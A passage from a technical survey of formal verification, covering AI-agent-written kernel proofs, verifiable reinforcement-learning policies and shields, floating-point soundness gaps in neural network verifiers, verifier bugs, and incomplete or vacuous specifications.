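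Proofs at this level are also fragile, since a small change to the source can move addresses throughout the machine code. Few human teams would have accepted that much tedious repair work after every change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times during the project. In the 25 cases they could measure, the agents needed a median of 35 minutes and two human prompts to repair the proof, and the slowest repair took 12.2 hours.

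### What stays scarce

If a proof takes a few dollars and a few hours, the limiting resource is people who can decide what to prove. Both large projects relied on verification experts. Of Ebner's 182 prompts, 68 were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!" But on the fifth day he noticed that the agent was using an unsuitable style of proof, and about 28,000 lines had to be moved to a different logic. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall method themselves, and their prompts total 160,000 words.

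People also have to read and understand the theorem the agents proved, though not the 1.6 million lines of proof, which the checker verifies. For xv6, the definitions that give the main theorem its meaning take up 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 for the standard model of the processor. Some of those lines describe what each command may print, and others describe the memory, the disk and the console. In SafeJIT, two bugs survived the first proof because the model of the surrounding system relied on overly optimistic assumptions.

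Models can write specifications too, but no verifier can check whether a specification matches what the user wants. Tests help to some extent. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues ran their expert-reviewed specifications on deliberately wrong answers and found 60 incomplete ones. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, some agent-written security code passed every proof even though its key derivation was transposed, because nobody had specified a property that ruled this out.

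## Replacing or guarding a learned policy with a verified program

For many control tasks, people can formally specify only part of what they want. An engineer can specify that a car must not hit a wall, but nobody has a formal definition of good driving. *Reinforcement learning* can train a network without one. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. The resulting rule for choosing an action in each state is called a *policy*.

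Proving something about the policy itself involves all the difficulties of verifying neural networks, so researchers have tried to verify a program instead. Some replace the trained network with a simpler program, and others keep the network but let a program override it when necessary.

### Teaching a decision tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) train a decision tree to imitate a trained network. Each branching node compares one state variable with a threshold, for example to check whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the right, and each leaf gives an action. Every leaf therefore covers a box of states that share the same action. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, so a verifier has to consider at most 385 boxes, instead of the exponentially many combinations of ReLU states in a network.

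The tree needs a teacher because training one directly works badly. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, an older method for learning trees scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. The algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, called VIPER, goes like this:

1. Run the current policy (the network at first, later the newest tree) and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
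3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new tree on a sample of the examples in which important states appear more often.
5. Repeat, and keep the best tree.

Step 1 uses the tree's own runs because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never visit, and the tree has to learn how to recover from them. In step 4, the weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a.

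Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the network, and V(s) is the total expected if the network also chooses the first action. The weight is thus the most reward that a single wrong move could lose. In Atari Pong, it is large just before the ball reaches the paddle and small when the ball is far away. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play the game perfectly, compared with 7,967 for an earlier algorithm without these weights.

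For five random states of that game, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the state can change before the tree's action does. This took under three seconds per state. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states, for a network trained on the same game, and had no answer on the fifth after an hour. (Network verifiers have become much faster since, so the gap would probably be smaller today.)

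Robustness doesn't imply that the tree wins. Proving that it wins requires a formula for how the game moves. "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" had no such formula for Atari Pong, so it used a simplified version with one paddle at the bottom and walls on the other three sides. A tree with 31 nodes played this version perfectly in 50 test games. The paper then tried to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean, by induction, that the tree never loses. The solver found a counterexample, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle can oscillate and miss it.

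Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by hand, adding one node that chooses a safer action in the problem region. The proof then succeeded, as it did when they instead lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. Each verification run took less than five seconds.

The original network did not fail on that counterexample, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it fails on others. The guarantee covers only the tree, so anyone who wants it has to deploy the tree instead of the network. The guarantee also takes the ball's position and speed as given. In Atari Pong, the network plays from the screen image, while the tree receives seven numbers that other software has extracted from that image. No proof about the tree can reveal a mistake in that software.

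A tree can also match its teacher's perfect score yet lack a property the teacher never learned. For the pole on a cart, a tree with a single comparison scores 200, the maximum, as the network does. A solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. To prove that a tree brings the pole back to rest from a small region around the upright position, Bastani and colleagues had to use a different teacher, a classical controller designed for stability.

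Their largest tree, which controls a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, has 9,757 nodes, and they report no proof about it. The 2024 paper *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out that people can't follow the computations of deep trees like VIPER's. A solver can still check such a tree, but repairing one by hand, as was done with the Pong tree, would be much harder.

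### Recovering the algorithm from the weights

VIPER copies a network's behaviour without examining its internal workings. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system meant to recover the algorithm a network has learned and write it as Python code. MIPS works on small *recurrent networks*, which read a list one item at a time. At each step, such a network updates a few stored numbers, its hidden state, using their old values and the next item. Its output depends on the hidden state. The networks perform tasks on lists of numbers, so they are not policies, but the aim is still to replace a network with a program.

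For adding two binary numbers, MIPS first looks for the smallest network that gets every test right, which has only two numbers in its hidden state. It rewrites the weights in a simpler equivalent form and collects about 10,000 hidden states from the training examples. They fall into four tight clusters, as many as two bits can distinguish, so MIPS replaces the hidden state with two bits, a and b. The network is now a small look-up table, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce it. With c and d as the next two input bits, it finds

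new a = b xor c xor d
new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise.

This is ordinary column addition in base two, where a is the output digit and b is the carry. Other recovered programs are correct but odd. For example, the program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each number it reads, and outputs 884 minus the result.

Michaud and colleagues report that MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, after they excluded every task that the networks failed to learn perfectly. The figure is therefore the share of successful networks that MIPS could decode. Many of the tasks are also similar. In 14 of the 32 it solved, the program only has to return one item from the list or add up several. GPT-4 Turbo, the language model they used for comparison, solved 30 tasks from examples, but did not solve 13 of the 32 that MIPS did.

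Size alone doesn't explain which networks MIPS fails on. It failed on the network that tracks the largest number in its input so far, even though that network's hidden state is a single number. It also failed on addition in every base from three to seven. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity blur the clusters, so a few entries in the look-up table are wrong and no simple formula fits. Other networks, such as those that find the most common number in a list, store information in continuous values, so there is no finite set of states to find. Policies for physical systems usually work with continuous values too, so MIPS would probably fail on them for the same reason.

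"Solved" here means 100% accuracy on tests. Michaud and colleagues proved only the binary adder correct, after translating it by hand into Dafny. Their proof covers ten-bit numbers, and a computer could have tried all of the roughly one million pairs. The proof is also about the program, whereas Gross and colleagues used their understanding of a transformer to prove a bound on the transformer's own accuracy.

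### Working out which actions to block

An engineer who wants to keep the network can guard it with a *shield*, a program synthesised from a specification that overrides the policy's unsafe actions while it runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues use reactive synthesis to compute shields from a temporal logic specification and a simplified model of the environment.

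Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open inflow valve adds one to two litres per second, and people draw off up to one litre per second. The specification requires

G (level > 0)
G (level < 100)

and also that the valve, once switched, keeps its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The cost of heating depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance. The network has to learn that part, and the shield ignores it.

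The synthesiser works backwards from disaster. In the model, any level from 1 to 99 litres is safe.

- At 98 litres, with a valve that must stay open for one more second, the level could reach 100. The synthesiser removes this state from the safe set.
- At 96 litres, with two more seconds to go, the level could reach 98 with one second to go. That state is already gone, so this one goes too.
- At 94 litres with the valve closed, there is still a way out, because the valve can stay closed. The state remains, but opening the valve could lead to the state at 96 litres, so the shield blocks that action.

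The shield allows the valve to open at 93 litres or below, because three seconds of inflow from 93 litres can raise the level to 99 at most. It allows the valve to close only at 4 litres or above, because three seconds of outflow from 4 litres could leave as little as 1. A filter that checked only the next second would allow the valve to open at 94 litres, and two seconds later there might be no safe action.

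The synthesiser repeats the removal until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the modelled environment does. For the tank, the whole game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield allows every action that is certain to keep the system in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks no more than it has to, given what the model permits.

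This guarantee covers the combined system of network and shield, not the network alone, both during and after training. It holds for any network, regardless of size. In one version of the method, the shield replaces an unsafe action and the network receives the reward for the replacement as if it had chosen that action. Nothing then discourages the network from proposing unsafe actions, and it may come to depend on the shield. Even when training penalises those proposals, the shield has to stay on after training because the network might still make them.

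In the experiments, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It never crashed with a shield and learned faster than without one, when it was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shielded network never broke this rule and scored as well as the unshielded one.

The Seaquest network plays from the screen image, but its shield gets the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would have to measure these, so the guarantee would depend on its instruments. The guarantee also depends on the model, so it no longer applies if a burst pipe drains three litres per second from the tank.

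A shield of this type also doesn't guarantee that the system does anything useful, since a robot can avoid every wall by never moving. A requirement that something good eventually happens is called a *liveness* property, and *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies shields that preserve such properties.

### A shield for continuous motion

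Listing every state is easy for a water tank, but not for a system with 18 variables, which has 10^36 states if each variable takes 100 values. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) instead describe the safe region with a formula. Like Bastani and colleagues, they first fit a program to a trained network.

One of their examples is an upright pendulum, controlled by a network with hidden layers of 240 and 200 units. The program has the form

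action = θ₁ · angle + θ₂ · angular velocity,

so the synthesiser has only two numbers to find. It nudges them at random, simulates the result, and moves towards values that imitate the network more closely, with a large penalty for any run that becomes unsafe. It arrives at −12.05 and −5.87, which means that the program pushes against the direction in which the pendulum is leaning and moving.

A solver then looks for a polynomial barrier function E for this program, with the signs reversed so that E is positive in unsafe states. The states where E ≤ 0 form an *invariant*, here a region that the program can't leave.

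If the solver finds no such polynomial, the synthesiser halves the region of starting states and tries again. Once it succeeds, it picks a starting state that no invariant covers yet and looks for another program there. This is counterexample-guided synthesis with uncovered starting states as the counterexamples. The final program is a chain of cases, with one simple formula for each region. A version of the pendulum task that allows a lean of at most 23 degrees needed three cases. The search might never end, but it did on all 15 control tasks that Zhu and colleagues tried, taking between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes.

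They also tested whether the network was needed. For a pendulum with a strict limit on the force, they tried many times to train a safe linear program directly and failed, but they found one quickly when they used the network as a guide.

Zhu and colleagues state that the proof about the program doesn't apply to the network, so they run both. At each step, the shield uses the model to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies inside the invariant, the shield allows the action; otherwise, it uses the program's action. The guarantee again covers the combined system, assuming the model's equations of motion. These equations are approximate because they treat time as a series of small steps and replace some terms with polynomials.

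### What a proof costs in performance

This table shows results that Zhu and colleagues report for six of the tasks, from 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settles, so lower is better.

| Task | State variables | Failures, network alone | Shield interventions | Steps, network with shield | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
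| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The shield prevented all the failures. The program alone is also safe, but it was slower than the shielded network on all 15 tasks, by 3% to a factor of 3.5. Replacing the network with something simple enough to verify therefore reduces performance. Keeping the shielded network recovers most of that loss but increases running time by 2% to 21%.

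Shielding works best when the network is already good. On most tasks the shield overrode fewer than one decision in 2,000, but on the oscillator it overrode nearly 2%, and about a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. When Zhu and colleagues added an obstacle to the self-driving task without retraining the network, they built a new shield in six and a half minutes, while training a network of that size took at least 25. The new shield kept the car from crashing by overriding the network on about 2% of steps, but the network still hadn't learned to drive around the obstacle.

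A more flexible formula for the invariant can give the network more freedom. In a separate test on the pendulum, raising the degree of the polynomial from four to eight cut interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. On the self-driving car, the same change had little effect on the number of interventions and raised the extra running time from 7% to 27%. For the platoon of eight cars, the solver found no invariant of degree eight within two hours.

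Decision trees show a similar trade-off between size and performance. In Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, VIPER needed 31 nodes to tie the opponent, 127 to reach 20, and 769, six times as many, to reach 21. The large half-cheetah tree scored 4,014, 4% below the network's 4,189. A tree can therefore nearly match a network on harder tasks, but it may then be too big for the available proof methods.

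### When the environment is uncertain

The water-tank shield assumes the worst case its model allows. That works when the worst case is two litres per second, but a pedestrian could step in almost any direction, and a robot that must be safe against every possible step may be unable to move. Newer shields therefore often accept a small, stated probability of failure. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses how to guarantee such a probability when actions have random outcomes.

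*Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes a planner for a robot in a crowd. A model trained on data predicts where each pedestrian will go. A statistical method called *conformal prediction* uses the size of the model's past errors to draw a margin around each prediction, wide enough to contain the pedestrian's true position with a chosen probability. The planner builds a new shield around these margins while the robot is moving. Kwiatkowska reports that the planner outperformed earlier methods on real data. The guarantee covers the shielded robot and holds with the chosen probability. It is based on statistics about pedestrians instead of fixed limits on what they can do.

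The robot also can't observe everything that matters, which makes shields harder to compute because the synthesiser has to allow for every state the robot might be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits such a problem into smaller models that share information, and computes their shields in parallel. This makes synthesis faster without weakening the shield, but the paper still names scalability as the thing shielding needs to improve. Kwiatkowska similarly complains that, across the whole field, models are growing more complex and the use of certification is lagging behind.

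## From the proved model to the running system

Most proofs about neural networks assume that the network computes with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Deployed networks usually use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of almost every operation. A single unit in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier may add up 3,072 products, with a little rounding each time.

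### Sums that depend on their order

The 64-bit format known as double precision stores 53 significant binary digits. It can represent 2^53 and 2^53 + 2 exactly, but not the whole number between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that a sum can depend on its order. On a computer that rounds towards minus infinity and works from left to right,

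2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0
2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 2^53 + 1 down to 2^53 before it subtracts, so the 1 disappears. In the second, the large numbers cancel first and nothing needs rounding. The result also depends on precision, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit one.

Rounding can break a property of even a one-line function. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

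A verifier usually can't determine the order in which the deployed network will perform its operations. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that ONNX, the file format in which verifiers read networks, doesn't specify this order. The software that runs the network may split a sum between processor cores, merge two layers into one, or choose among several algorithms for the same layer. Some of these choices can differ between runs, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image.

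### Sound on paper, unsound when deployed

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness.

A verifier's bounds can be correct in exact arithmetic but exclude the running system's output, because rounding errors depend on the order of addition. Careful verifiers compute with intervals, rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up so that the interval always contains the exact result. Suppose such a verifier evaluates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 from left to right in double precision. No step needs rounding, so it returns an interval containing only 1. But a computer that starts by adding 1 to 2^53 rounds the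 sum back to 2^53, and outputs 0 after the subtraction. If the verifier had used that order, its interval would have run from 0 to 2 and included both results.

Interval arithmetic would give a valid lower bound if the verifier added the numbers in the order that produces the lowest output. But Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find that order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

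They also tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which is part of α,β-CROWN, and misled all of them into certifying a network that gives wrong answers in some deployments.

The problem was already known for ordinary trained networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) considered five ways the software library PyTorch can compute a convolution, the main operation in image networks, each with different rounding. For each, they found pairs of nearby images that the network classified differently, although a verifier had certified the first image as robust. This required images on the edge of robustness, which they made by adjusting the brightness of natural ones.

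### How much rounding matters

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how often rounding overturns a certificate. He studied a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses a number L to limit how quickly the network's *margin* can change. The margin is the lead of the winning class's score over another class's score. If moving the image by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d, the answer stays the same within a distance ε whenever

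margin > L·ε

for every other class.

On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, his search refuted no certificate for a test image. When he changed the weights to amplify the rounding errors, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier still certified most of the MNIST test images at the normal radius. But 24 of the certificates for the altered MNIST network were false, as were 204 for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for a CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of that network's certificates. The search was incomplete, so it may have missed others.

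Rounding therefore poses little risk to someone who trains and verifies their own network, as long as the property holds with some slack, which h ≤ 1 in the earlier example does not. The risk is greater for a company that relies on a verifier's certification when it accepts a network from a stranger.

### Closing the gap, and what it costs

One remedy is to leave room for the rounding. Murray's own certifier requires

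margin > L·ε + E,

where E is a proven limit on how much rounding can change the comparison, both at the image itself and anywhere within ε of it. The table shows the share of test images certified for three networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. In the last column, he tightened E by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment.

| Images | Exact arithmetic assumed | With allowance E | With tightened E |
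|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Allowing for rounding removes almost none of the certificates for the EMNIST digits, but more than half of those for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The two networks have the same architecture, so network size doesn't explain the difference. The allowance grows with the magnitude of the input, and a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an EMNIST one. On average, E is about 8% of L·ε for EMNIST and 109% for CIFAR-10.

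This is still much better than the alternative Murray compared it with, an older verifier called GPUPoly that can also account for 32-bit rounding. GPUPoly certifies and correctly classifies 41.26% of the CIFAR-10 images in exact arithmetic, but only 0.02% when it accounts for rounding.

An allowance can in principle cover the order problem too, because the textbook limit on the rounding error of a sum holds for any order of addition. Murray's guarantee does depend on other details of the deployment. It assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately to the nearest value and keeps extremely small numbers. The popular library TensorFlow replaces those small numbers with zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so he ran the networks with other software. (He also worked out the theory for that case, but without a machine-checked proof.)

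The allowance removes no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but removes all of them in 16-bit arithmetic. This is awkward because, as Manino and colleagues point out, specialised AI chips may favour 16-bit and even 8-bit formats.

Software verifiers can also check the code that will run. Manino and colleagues wrote networks and parts of networks as C programs, which make the order of operations explicit. They gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 problems, mostly with known answers, and 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, a verifier gave the right verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. The average success rate was 42% for single layers, but 3% and 0% for two sets from VNN-COMP, whose networks each have a few hundred units.

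Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms about code that meets its specification. The other ten, all from the tool PeSCo, were dangerous errors that declared faulty code safe. The verifier ESBMC made no errors and solved 162 problems.

Fixed-point arithmetic removes the order problem because it stores numbers as integers with a fixed scale, and adding integers gives the same result in any order unless the sum becomes too large for the format. Engineers already convert many networks to 8-bit integers to save memory and power. But the conversion can reduce accuracy, and because it changes the network, the proof has to be about the converted version. Cordeiro and colleagues add that integers need fundamentally different representations from the ones in mainstream verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Existing methods for verifying integer networks use integer programming or solvers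 that work on individual bits.

The last option is to make the deployment deterministic, so that it always performs the same operations in the same order. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation is then practically sound if it follows exactly that order and uses the same precision and rounding, but they don't provide a verifier that does this. PyTorch lets engineers fix the choice of algorithm, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues the standard program for running ONNX files does not. Fixing the order also limits the reordering that makes parallel hardware fast, and the proof may no longer apply after a software update or on a different chip.

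### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a large program written for speed, and it can have bugs of its own. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 counted each tool's wrong verdicts, together with any claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample. They did this twice. The first count accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the property when the organisers run the network themselves. The second also accepts one that misses by up to 10⁻⁶. These are the results that Kaulen and colleagues give for the regular track:

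| Verifier | Valid proofs, zero tolerance | Errors, zero tolerance | Errors, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 55 | 437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 0 | 19 |

A rule that is more lenient towards counterexamples produces more errors, because every counterexample that the organisers newly accept contradicts any tool that claimed to have proved the property. Each tool's valid proofs fell by exactly as much as its errors rose, which for SobolBox was 382. Some of the proofs now counted as errors may still be correct in exact arithmetic, because a counterexample that misses by less than 10⁻⁶ may not be a real one.

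The organisers introduced the tolerance because some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. Rounding can make a network's output on a counterexample depend on the hardware, which the organisers had not noticed in earlier competitions. Manino and colleagues found a similar problem when they translated VNN-COMP networks into C. For two of the properties, none of the eleven counterexamples from the competition worked on the translated network.

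A verifier with a zero in the table may still have bugs, because on most problems the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team therefore contributed SoundnessBench, a set of problems in which every property is false but some counterexamples are designed to be hard for ordinary attacks to find. A verifier that claims a proof on this set probably has a bug.

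### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also record its reasoning so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. The checker doesn't have to search for anything, and people need to trust only the checker.

The small network h from the second section shows what such a record contains. In the case where unit A is active and B is inactive, h = x1 − x2. To show that h can't exceed 1 there, the record lists two limits of the input box and says to add them:

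x1 ≤ 1
−x2 ≤ 0
x1 − x2 ≤ 1

The checker confirms the addition. In general, the record gives a multiplier for each inequality, and the weighted sum must contradict the claim that a counterexample exists. The record contains one such calculation for every closed case, so it can become very long when branch and bound needs many cases. The checker also confirms that the cases cover all the inputs.

Marabou can produce proofs of this kind for networks with ReLU and several similar activation functions. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it rounds too. A second checker, written in the programming language Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but is slower. Their comparison of tools lists proof certificates for Marabou but not for α,β-CROWN. Other groups, including the developers of NeuralSAT, are working on the problem.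 Kaulen and colleagues say that a longer-term goal for the competition is to require a proof for every claim that a property holds.

These proofs guard against bugs in the verifier, but not against rounding errors. A checker that uses exact fractions can confirm a theorem about the real-valued network, but the deployed network may still behave differently because it rounds its arithmetic.

### What a verified program relies on

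Synthesised and verified programs have a trusted base too. For a program written in Dafny, apart from the specification, it includes

- the verifier and the SMT solver that it calls;
- the compilers that turn the program into machine code;
- the libraries, the operating system and the code that passes data in and out;
- the processor and memory.

A proof in Lean replaces the first item with Lean's small kernel. A proof about machine code, like those for xv6 and SafeJIT, also removes the compilers from the list, but requires a correct model of the processor. The guarantee for a synthesised program depends on much the same things. The synthesiser can be left off the list if a separate tool checks its output, as Egolf and colleagues did for cvc5 and ltlsynt.

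The best evidence about where verified systems go wrong is still the 2017 study of verified distributed systems by Fonseca and colleagues. All 16 bugs they found were outside the verified protocols, and some were in the code that connects the verified parts to everything else. This code is a natural place for bugs because a proof about a protocol has to rely on assumptions about it, for example that a message arrives as another computer sent it. If the code that unpacks messages corrupts one, the protocol receives an input that the proof doesn't cover.

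In Murray's newer experiments, from 2026, the certifier built by Tobler and colleagues issued false certificates. Tobler and colleagues had formally verified the certifier, and it calculates in exact fractions, so neither its code nor its own rounding caused the errors. Each certificate would have been correct if the network had also computed exactly, an assumption they had stated.

Murray proved the theory behind his replacement in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that people would run is a separate, unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. He checked that its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the verified certifier's outputs on three networks, and audited the rest.

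### The two trusted bases compared

| Must be right | Proof about a trained network | Verified or synthesised program |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | usually exact in the proof and rounded in use | often integers, which behave the same in both |
| Order of operations | usually left to the software and hardware that run the network | set by the program |
| Proof tool | usually the whole verifier, which often rounds too | an SMT-based verifier, or a small kernel |
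| Translation | from the training software to ONNX, and from there to the chip | the compilers, unless the proof covers machine code |
| Surroundings | sensors, image processing, hardware | input and output code, operating system, hardware |

The programs are in a stronger position than the networks in the first four rows, mainly because programming languages define what each operation does and network formats often don't. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a theorem about the exact machine code of an operating-system kernel. A large image classifier running on a GPU may not have a single fixed sequence of operations to prove a theorem about.

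Part of this advantage disappears when a program calculates with real numbers. The pendulum controller that Zhu and colleagues synthesised multiplies two measurements by constants and adds the results, and their proof assumes the arithmetic is exact. But the rounding error from these three operations is tiny and easy to bound, whereas in a network it builds up over thousands of operations and several layers.

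The last row is about equally difficult for both, because a proof about a controller doesn't rule out a faulty speed sensor, whether the controller is a network or ten lines of code.

A shield avoids some of these problems for the network it guards. It checks the action the network outputs on the running machine, so it doesn't matter how the network's sums were rounded or in what order their terms were added. The shield's own arithmetic still has to be right.

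## Whether the specification captures the goal

Even if the verifier, the compiler and the chip all work correctly, a proof only establishes what someone wrote down. The earlier specification for the maximum r of two integers x and y was

r ≥ x, and r ≥ y, and (r = x or r = y).

If its author forgets the last condition, a program that returns |x| + |y| meets the specification, because |x| + |y| is at least |x|, which is at least x, and the same goes for y. A verifier can prove this for every pair of integers, even though the program returns 8 instead of 5 when given 3 and 5.

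The shortened specification is *incomplete*. It rules out some wrong answers, such as 4, but allows any number that is large enough. A *vacuous* specification, such as "ensures true", rules out almost nothing. A precondition can also make a specification vacuous, because "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If P requires both x > y and y > x, every program satisfies the specification, whatever Q is.

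Contradictions are harder to notice when the conditions are complicated. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into a form that a proof assistant can check, gives an example involving the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. One assumption stated that a list of zeros was complete, and another put the zeros in order. The two assumptions contradicted each other, so any statement could be proved from them.

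### What Dafny proved about 1,625 programs

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much a verifier can leave unchecked when it accepts a program. They reproduced a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 small problems in HumanEval, and Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%). Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification.

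For the programs without a postcondition, Dafny proved that they stop and that every operation is legal, but nothing about their answers. Most of the answers were right anyway, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's standard tests. The difference between the acceptance rate and the test pass rate is much larger on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of 1,055 problems, where Dafny accepted 92% of the attempts but only 55% passed the tests. At least 3,900 accepted programs therefore gave wrong answers or didn't run.

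Vempaty and colleagues caution against reading too much into the 1.9%, because a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. Their check would reject a good postcondition such as "r = 2·x" if the programmer wrote it directly in the program. The prompt they reproduced also shows the model an example that has no postcondition and instead lists expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern, so the low figure isn't evidence that it can't write specifications. The figure does show that "99.1% verified" is a misleading summary of what this method produces.

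Their own system is stricter and rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to a separate specification, which another copy of the model writes first. They tested it on two sets of problems in Rust and counted only the programs in which every part had passed. On the first set, 124 of 1,080 such programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests, and on the second, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Possible causes are a wrong specification, the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that runs the tests, and the tests themselves, but the experiment can't separate them.

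A program can also be correct while its specification is wrong. On the second set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them passed all of that set's checks, two of which examine the specification. The other 781 most likely failed because of a faulty specification, since their code had already been verified and passed the tests. These programs probably work, but the evidence for that is the hidden tests rather than the proof.

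Counting postconditions wouldn't fix the measurement. In the reproduced method, programs with a postcondition passed their tests 6.5 to 14 percentage points less often than programs without one, depending on the problem set. This may be because the model wrote more postconditions for harder problems.

### Pixel boxes and "looks the same"

People want image classifiers to be locally robust because images that look the same should get the same answer. The specification uses a box of pixel values to define "looks the same", which is a crude approximation.

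A specification that covers only images in which each pixel changes by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, leaves out many images that a person would consider identical. Making the whole picture slightly brighter, by 0.15, exceeds that limit. So does moving a white digit one pixel to the left on its black background, because pixels along its edge change from 0 to 1.

A box can also include images it shouldn't. At a radius of 0.5, every box contains the same uniformly grey image, because pixel values range from 0 to 1 and every pixel in the grey image is 0.5. A classifier gives that image a single label, so it can't be robust at this radius for both a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7. The counterexample shows a fault in the specification rather than in the network. Engineers avoid this by choosing a small radius, but a smaller box leaves out even more of the images that look the same as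 the original.

The problem also arises with inputs other than images. One benchmark in the 2025 verification competition varies the electricity demand that a network receives as input. Its designers admit, in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, that the variations don't exactly match physical laws. A counterexample might therefore describe a pattern of demand that can't occur.

### A box that stands for "means the same"

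The safeNLP benchmark makes the same kind of substitution for language. Some laws require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks, and users can ask in many ways. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a small network that screens each message before it reaches the chatbot, so that a fixed rule can answer questions about the chatbot's identity. A second version of the screen recognises requests for medical advice.

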